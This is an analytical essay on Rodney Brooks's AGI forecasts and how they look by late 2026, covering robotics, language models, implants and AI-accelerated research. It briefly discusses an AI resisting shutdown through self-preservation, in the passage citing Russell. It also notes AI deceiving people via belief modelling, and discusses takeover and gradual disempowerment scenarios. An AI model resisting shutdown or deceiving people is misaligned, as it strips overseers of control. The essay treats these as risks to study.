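Brooks's argument could hold for a machine whose goal is to do what people would want, because its understanding of them would then guide what it does. That would be a good design, but an engineer would have to choose it and get it right. Russell asks for much the same thing when he says AI researchers should stop building machines that pursue a fixed objective.

Brooks also replied that people have lived with horses for thousands of years without needing a theorem about them, although horses are stronger than people and have desires of their own. Horses, however, have never been cleverer than their riders. He thought it a vain hope to prove mathematically that an AI shares human goals because, he said, large teams can't prove that even a 1,000-line program is safe from hackers. By then, researchers had proved important security properties of seL4, an operating-system kernel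 several times that long, though at great expense. Brooks may well be right that such proofs are out of reach for large AI systems, but that would be a reason to worry more.

Russell's article also has an answer to Brooks's timelines, although he aims it at another AI researcher, Andrew Ng. Russell argues that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because the right time to start depends on how long the preparation takes. Brooks could fairly have said that AGI, unlike the asteroid, has no known path, and that in 2014 researchers had little to practise on. The second reason for waiting became weaker as AI systems became capable enough to study.

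### Hundreds of years

Brooks's longest account of what was missing is "Steps Toward Super Intelligence", a series of four essays published on 15 July 2018. In the first, *How We Got Here*, he guesses that human-level AI will take a hundred years or more, and a little later suspects that it will take hundreds. He points out that physicists took 99 years to detect the gravitational waves that Einstein had predicted, and that controlled nuclear fusion has been forty years away for over sixty years. Both examples are slow, but physicists went from discovering nuclear fission to building a bomb in about seven years, and Brooks doesn't say how to tell in advance which kind of problem AI is. He also adapts Patrick Winston's raccoon example, saying how surprised people would be to meet a robot dolphin that dolphins had built.

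The fourth essay, *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, returns to the child-level abilities that Brooks had treated in 2008 as requirements for AGI, and presents them as goals for researchers. He writes that a two-year-old who has seen a single drawing of a giraffe will recognise a photo of one, a toy one or a live one. During a public talk, he once held up one of his own keys and asked a two-year-old girl what it was, and she told him, with some scorn, that it was a key.

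But he also now thought that a machine with all four abilities would be only a small part of the way to human-level intelligence. He refused to define the abilities formally or attach tests to them, because he had seen chatbot makers game the Turing test. Instead, informed people would have to judge for themselves after long experience with the machine. Brooks was right to worry about gaming, but his new rule lets a sceptic dismiss any success as mere performance.

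He also asked for a new kind of AI, programs that could take care of their own needs and ensure that they went on existing. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, depended on about 200 engineers to keep it running, and Brooks called it "a super basket case". Russell regards such self-preservation as a danger, because a machine with almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Brooks doesn't discuss this risk.

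### The dated predictions

*My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), published on 1 January 2018, lists predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel. Brooks marked each one "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or "not in my lifetime", by which he meant not before 2050. He promised to score the list every New Year's Day until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He deserves credit for this, because few forecasters make it so easy to check whether they were wrong.

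Three of Brooks's predictions are about minds. He said an AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse would come no earlier than 2030, and a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048. He said a robot with any real idea of its own existence, or of the existence of humans in the way a six-year-old understands them, would not come in his lifetime. All three predictions were still open in July 2026.

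These predictions are hard to score. Brooks never said how to recognise a mouse-level AI, only that explaining it would take a whole new blog post. The date is also hard to reconcile with his 2014 post, where he wrote that even lizard-level AI by 2044 would take spectacular luck.

The larger problem is that an AI could outdo every scientist alive without making any of the three predictions false, provided it had no robot body and no continuous existence. Brooks seems to have assumed that AI has to match simpler animals before it can match humans. He told the writer Martin Ford that he wasn't afraid of superintelligence arriving soon, because nobody had built anything nearly as good as an insect. But language models learned to write essays without first acquiring an insect's abilities.

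### How Brooks scored himself in 2026

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had held up pretty well and had, if anything, been a little too optimistic. He answered "No and yes" to his own question about whether he had seen large language models coming.

The "yes" refers to his prediction that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody would already have published papers on it by 2018. Language models became the next big thing in 2023, and the key paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, had come out in June 2017. The "no" is that he had no idea it would be language models. He admitted he was lucky with the date. At the beginning of 2023 he was still guessing that the next big thing would be a combination of neural networks and symbolic reasoning.

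Even the "yes" is generous, because Brooks had predicted something beyond deep learning, and language models are deep learning. He explains in the same scorecard that they consist of the same kind of neural network with many more layers. He was right that something would attract everyone's attention, but he expected it to replace deep learning, which instead continued to succeed.

He judged his prediction about conversational agents more strictly. He had expected that by 2025 companies would deploy an agent that keeps track of long-term context and doesn't fall into repetitive patterns. After ChatGPT's release, he counted half of this as correct. In 2026 he marked the rest as too optimistic because language models still lacked a proper memory of past events. He could arguably have counted that half as correct too, since some chatbots could by then store facts about their users between conversations.

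Brooks's most awkward prediction was that no driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points would operate in a major US city before 2032. By his own account, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this" eight years before that date. In January 2025 he introduced a category called "hemming and hawing" for predicted events that appear to have happened but with hidden human help.

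Waymo's cars do rely on human help. When the power failed across much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, they encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, and some sent requests for remote staff to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, and the waiting cars blocked intersections. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. Brooks is right that this isn't what companies promised in 2018, and whether the business ever makes money may depend on the cost of the helpers.

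Still, Brooks added the category seven years after he made the predictions, and here it lets him count as correct a prediction that looks wrong. A remote adviser who occasionally tells a car which way to turn is not driving it. It is probably fairest to say that Brooks was right about full autonomy and wrong about when people would be able to hail a taxi with nobody in it.

In July, Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, relaxed his definition to count services with remote helpers, but he did so for a different prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. The concession did not put that prediction at risk, because Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. Under the same relaxed rule, the 2032 prediction would be in serious doubt.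 His best remaining defence is that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his own door.

He also scored seven predictions before their dates had arrived, some about 18 months early. They include the one about 50 cities and two about robots, which he had said would not provide physical care to the elderly or carry parcels from a van into a house before 2028. He argued that nobody had yet given even a convincing demonstration of either. These predictions will very likely prove correct, and electric cars, at under 8.5% of US sales in 2025, were certainly not going to reach 30% in 2026. But it would have been better to wait, since he asks others to respect dates.

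Most of the predictions on the list are of the "no earlier than" kind, which fail only if something arrives early, so Brooks can be right about a technology that never arrives. The list is good evidence that company executives promised too much, which was his main target, but weaker evidence that he knows how fast AI will improve.

### Slow adoption and "success after success"

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, published on 1 August, Brooks (2026) blamed bad forecasts on people who confuse the speed of research or hype with the speed at which technology spreads. Even software, which costs nothing to copy, "typically takes 20 years or more to scale up", because businesses have to reorganise to use it and many prefer to let others go first. Bell Labs began developing Unix in 1969, and Linux, a free Unix-like system, appeared in 1991, but Microsoft didn't adopt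 Linux until 2012.

AI has spread faster than that by some measures. Less than four years after ChatGPT's release, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). A quarter of US businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). But McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. Brooks may still be right that rebuilding a company around a chatbot takes decades, even though trying one takes only an afternoon. He had made a similar point about jobs in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, denying that AI was about to eliminate coding as a job or replace scientists.

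None of this would slow an intelligence explosion much, because Good's feedback loop could run inside a single AI company that uses its own software as soon as it is ready, while other businesses wait to see whether it works for others.

On 8 November Brooks (2026), in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, wrote that neural networks and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, were having "tremendous success after success", a much stronger description than the "isolated event" of 2017. He compared them to steam power, which transformed the world repeatedly for about two hundred years but was the wrong technology for aeroplanes and rockets. He said that current methods may also reach a limit, but that nobody knows when, or how much they can achieve first. He therefore wants researchers to work on successors now, since new technologies take decades to become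 practical.

The comparison is less reassuring than he may have intended. Steam power caused the industrial revolution before it reached its limits, and AI systems may be able to help invent whatever comes after neural networks, whereas a steam engine could not help invent the petrol engine.

### What became of the merger

Brooks kept much of his 2008 position. He still believed that human-level AI was possible in principle, would come gradually into a world that had changed along the way, and had to learn what small children know. He also still doubted that brains and computation are the same thing, and in 2014 called equating them an "intellectual shortcut".

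In these years Brooks stopped using the merger of humans and machines as an argument, though he never renounced the idea. A reader asked in the comments on *Future of Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (Brooks 2017), the index page for his essays, whether he would return to the subject of *Flesh and Machines*. The reply, evidently from Brooks, was that he had no plans to, "not for any negative reason", but because other issues concerned him more at the moment. He also mentioned a new programme on neural interfaces at DARPA, the US military's research agency. None of the predictions he scored in 2026 is about implants.

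In 2008 Brooks could say that AGI might be only ten years away and still argue that machines would not take over, because he expected people to keep up by merging with them. Without that merger, his case against a takeover depends on AGI being far off, or on people getting enough warning from weaker machines and time to act on it.

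## How the essay's predictions have held up

In 2008 Brooks thought it might take 10 years or 100 to build a machine with the four child-level abilities, and 10 turned out to be too few. By December 2026 language models could converse at least as well as a four-year-old, and they passed many written tests of social understanding, though psychologists disagree about what that shows. The models' vision was excellent in some ways and worse than a small child's in others. Robots were still much clumsier than a six-year-old but were improving quickly.

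### Vision and language

Taken literally, Brooks's requirement for vision has more or less been met. A current chatbot will identify a suede oxford in a photo as a shoe, even if that design is new to it. But the same models can fail at visual tasks that look much easier.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collected 388 picture questions that need little language, such as following a line through a tangle or finding two identical shapes. Sixteen adults got 94.1% right. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7%, and GPT-5.2 got 34.4%. On questions that involved counting the blocks in a stack, some of them hidden, the adults were always right and the best model was right about a fifth of the time. The researchers also gave 20 of the questions to 80 pupils at one school, 20 each at the ages of 3, 6, 10 and 12. Gemini was the only model that consistently beat the three-year-olds,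 but it scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds.

We can't tell precisely which age a model has reached from twenty questions at one school, and stronger models have come out since January. But the gap between models and adults on the full test is much too large to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues think the gap arises because the models turn pictures into something like a verbal description and lose the exact shapes. In one puzzle, lines led from a cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three bins, and Gemini switched to the wrong line where two of them crossed.

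Newer models still make mistakes of this kind. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a photo of a library shelf with gaps between the books. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered, on three attempts each, that two more books wouldn't fit. Elorian chose which examples to publish, so we can't infer from them how common such mistakes are.

Brooks would probably say that anyone who concludes that a model can see like a two-year-old because it can recognise a shoe is mistaking performance for competence. He would be right on this point, because a machine can recognise shoes without the other visual abilities that accompany this skill in a child.

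Language is the clearest success. Chatbots now cope with the idioms, unfinished sentences and bad grammar that Brooks had thought mostly beyond computers, and will correct a foreign speaker's mistakes if asked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that researches a question online, formats a legal document and fills in a tax return, none of which a four-year-old can do. Brooks's requirement was about what a machine can do, and models now meet it, although they learn from far more language than any child hears and so may tell us little about how children learn to talk.

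### Social understanding

Psychologists call Brooks's story about the chocolate bar a false-belief test, because the child has to keep track of what the mother wrongly believes. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, wrote 40 tasks of this kind to test language models and published the results in 2024. A model was counted as solving a task only if it also answered seven variations correctly, including some in which the character knew the truth. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about the same as six-year-olds in earlier studies. A model from late 2022 had solved 20%.

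Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, had already shown that small changes to a story could mislead an earlier model. In one of his stories, a bag labelled "chocolate" is full of popcorn. The model correctly predicted that a woman who read the label would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still predicted that she would expect chocolate, although she could see the popcorn. He argued that failures like this should count for more than a good average score, because a system that understood beliefs wouldn't make such mistakes.

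Kosinski's variations partly answer this objection, since a model that always gives the false-belief answer would fail them. But both sets of stories have been on the internet for years, and later models may have learned from them, so a high score today is harder to interpret than one from 2023.

Another problem is that children usually take these tests with picture books while models nearly always get text, as Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) point out in *LEVANTE-bench*. They gave models the illustrated version, along with five other kinds of task, and compared them with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. On the questions about beliefs and emotions, the larger models answered like the more able children and the smallest models like the less able ones. This is some evidence that the same things are difficult for models and children. The resemblance didn't extend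 to every task. All the models scored close to chance when they had to tell a rotated shape from its mirror image.

Even the illustrated stories are easier than what Brooks described. The girl in his example has to notice for herself, in a busy kitchen, that her mother has left the room and that this matters. In a test story, the relevant facts are already picked out. So models have much of the reasoning that Brooks wanted, but less of the perception. The reasoning alone may cause trouble, because a machine that can work out what somebody wrongly believes can also work out how to deceive them, and it needs only text to do so.

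### Dexterity

Brooks is most confident in his scepticism about robot dexterity. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that investors are wasting hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps billions, on training humanoid robots. He posted it on 26 September 2025, according to *Roboticist Rodney Brooks says humanoid robots matching human skills is 'pure fantasy'* (Edwards, 2025).

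Brooks bases his argument on touch. A human hand has around 17,000 sensors for light touch, and people rely on them constantly. He describes an experiment in which a person lights a match easily, but takes several times as long after her fingertips are numbed. Companies were training humanoids mainly on video of people at work, which doesn't record what the people felt. He adds that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already had good ways of capturing sound, pictures and writing as data, but that nobody has developed an equivalent for touch.

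Brooks has a financial interest in scepticism about humanoid robots. He co-founded Robust.AI, which sells wheeled warehouse robots, and its website features Fernholz's profile, *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, in which Brooks argues that the humanoid craze is doomed. He also has a lifelong habit of looking for what everyone in a field assumes and trying, in his words, to "negate that thing". Neither fact makes his argument wrong, and few people have put more robots into customers' homes.

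The best evidence against Brooks comes from robots that manage without touch. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of challenges for humanoids says he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone, using a model trained on recordings of hundreds of demonstrations in which a person operated the robot by remote control. The designer concluded that he had "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers could do.

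Google DeepMind's robots have succeeded far more often at some tasks than at others. In July 2026 its Gemini Robotics 2 model, controlling a humanoid with multi-fingered hands, unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in only 36% of the time, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. It tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts and managed a ziplock bag in 40%. In November the company announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 and reported that a humanoid running its models had sorted car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, the robot took metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, at plants in Hungary and Germany. DeepMind didn't disclose the number of trials or how long each one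 took. This is useful work, but it is one task with one type of object, and Brooks had allowed in 2008 that a robot might manage that.

General-purpose language models can now control robots as well. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and was then tested on ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

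Cloth and shoelaces are difficult for robots to handle because they change shape when touched. The robotics company XDOF tests this on real two-armed robots, with 16 tasks repeated 30 times each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model was the first to tie a knot in a rope and the first to spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

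Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) found the same speed-up across several benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in three months. Playground, which sells evaluations of robots, calculates that at this pace the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark within another year. Brooks's warning about extrapolating curves applies here, since the trend covers only three months.

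Brooks was right that no robot has the dexterity of a six-year-old, and it is too early to call his 2025 forecast wrong. But robots have already done several things that seemed to need touch, so his touch-based argument for the forecast looks weaker than it did. The argument is strongest for one of his 2008 examples, finding an object by feel in a pocket or bag, because a camera can't see inside.

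### Implants and unaided machines

Brooks's fourth prediction was that people would merge with their machines before any standalone superintelligence existed. That merger has progressed considerably under the broadest definition of a brain-computer interface, which includes cochlear implants. More than a million people have received these implants, compared with the thousands Brooks mentioned in 2000.

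Far fewer people have implants that read signals from the brain to control a computer. By the end of 2023, fewer than a hundred people had taken part in trials of such devices. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had about twenty trial participants at the start of 2026. Even if the total has grown several times over since 2023, it is in the hundreds. Nearly all of them are paralysed, and they use the implants to move a cursor, type, control a robotic arm or produce speech.

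The devices have improved more than the sceptics of 2008 expected. Nordmann complained that year that users could send only about five letters a minute. In 2023 a Stanford team decoded a paralysed woman's attempted speech at 62 words a minute, a little under half the speed of ordinary conversation, although about a quarter of the words were wrong when she could use a large vocabulary. Brooks's 2003 guess that wireless internet connections to the brain might exist by 2020 was also good. In 2020 researchers in Australia reported that two paralysed men were using a wireless implant, together with an eye tracker, to send email and shop online. But the devices have not gone from repairing lost abilities to enhancing normal ones, and a healthy person with a keyboard still does better than a patient with an implant.

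Meanwhile, AI has gone well beyond what any person could do. The most striking example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which people produced with AI and without needing implants. Mathematicians had been trying to settle this conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers since 1859.

But one proof doesn't make an AI superintelligent. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave those two models and four others real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. Brooks's order of events could still prove correct, but only if AI stalled for a long time while implants went from helping a few hundred paralysed people to enhancing most of humanity. I don't know of any trend in that direction, and Brooks didn't offer one.

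Brooks's prediction of a merger has a better chance if merging can also mean using AI through a screen. So far Bostrom has been right that a healthy person needs nothing more than that. Hong's result suggests that a person working with a model can still add something the model lacks. In that sense people are a step ahead of the machines for now, but they will stay ahead only while they have something to add.

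The same evidence counts against Brooks's suggestion that higher intelligence rests on the four child-level abilities. If a system can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't put a shirt in a washing machine, its mathematical ability doesn't depend on having a child's dexterity.

### Fast progress or an explosion

Brooks was right that AI would improve over many generations of machines, driven by commercial pressure. It is still unclear whether AI has begun to speed up its own development, as I. J. Good predicted.

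Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so Claude was in effect helping to grade itself, and deciding who "led" a piece of work is a matter of judgement. Claude also agreed more often with the human researcher about what to do next at difficult points in real research sessions, rising from 51% of the time in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

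A share of 26% doesn't imply a large speed-up. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people took as long as before over the remaining 74%, the whole job would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). This is only a rough guide, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead and does some work that nobody would otherwise have done. But it fits what the company reported that month. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but did not yet believe it was twice as fast.

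The same arithmetic gives people who take comfort in gradual progress a reason to worry. If the machine does 50% of the work, the work goes at most twice as fast. At 90% the limit is ten times as fast, and at 99% it is a hundred times. The machine's share could rise smoothly for years, with most of the acceleration coming only when machines took over the last few human tasks.

If AI's ability doubles every year, progress is fast but steady, and people can plan for it. In an intelligence explosion, each doubling makes the next one quicker. For example, if the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, the second takes 9.6 months, the third 7.7, and so on. On paper, an infinite number of doublings would fit into five years (12 ÷ 0.2 = 60 months). In reality, some resource would run out first. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, described by The Decoder,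 AI development is fully self-improving and only the supply of computing power limits the pace.

The Next Web also reports that the length of task AI can reliably complete was doubling roughly every four months, down from every seven. The start of an intelligence explosion would shorten the doubling time, but so would much higher spending on chips and researchers, and companies have been spending much more on both. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know whether the doubling time keeps shrinking when spending grows no faster than before. Until we know that, the evidence is compatible with both Brooks's "period" and the early part of Good's feedback loop.

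### Losing control without an explosion

Even if Brooks is right that there will be no intelligence explosion, gradual progress may not be safe. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control of their future through many small steps, without a hostile machine or any single breakthrough.

The argument starts from the fact that economies and governments have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives ordinary people some influence even where their formal rights are weak. If AI can do the work more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that can raise its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. Each decision to hand over a task may be sensible for whoever makes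 it. But the losses of influence reinforce one another, because people with less economic power find it harder to get the laws that would protect them.

One objection is that voters would notice and stop it. They keep their formal powers for most of the process, and slow change gives them time. But they would have to act against strong competitive pressure, and a country that held back alone might fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for international coordination as well as regulation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out a different problem, which is that scenarios like this one assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment or political breakdown, though undesirable in themselves, might well slow the process by interrupting the investment and chip supply that the advance depends on.

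Brooks's merger of humans and machines was meant to deal with a machine that takes over from "us", and it does much less to stop employers from replacing workers. An employer who can rent the machine part of a merged worker on its own has no reason to pay for the human part, unless the brain adds something worth its cost. As long as it does, the person keeps some bargaining power and Brooks's argument works. Otherwise, an implant leaves its owner as replaceable as anyone else, and dependent on the company that supplies the updates.
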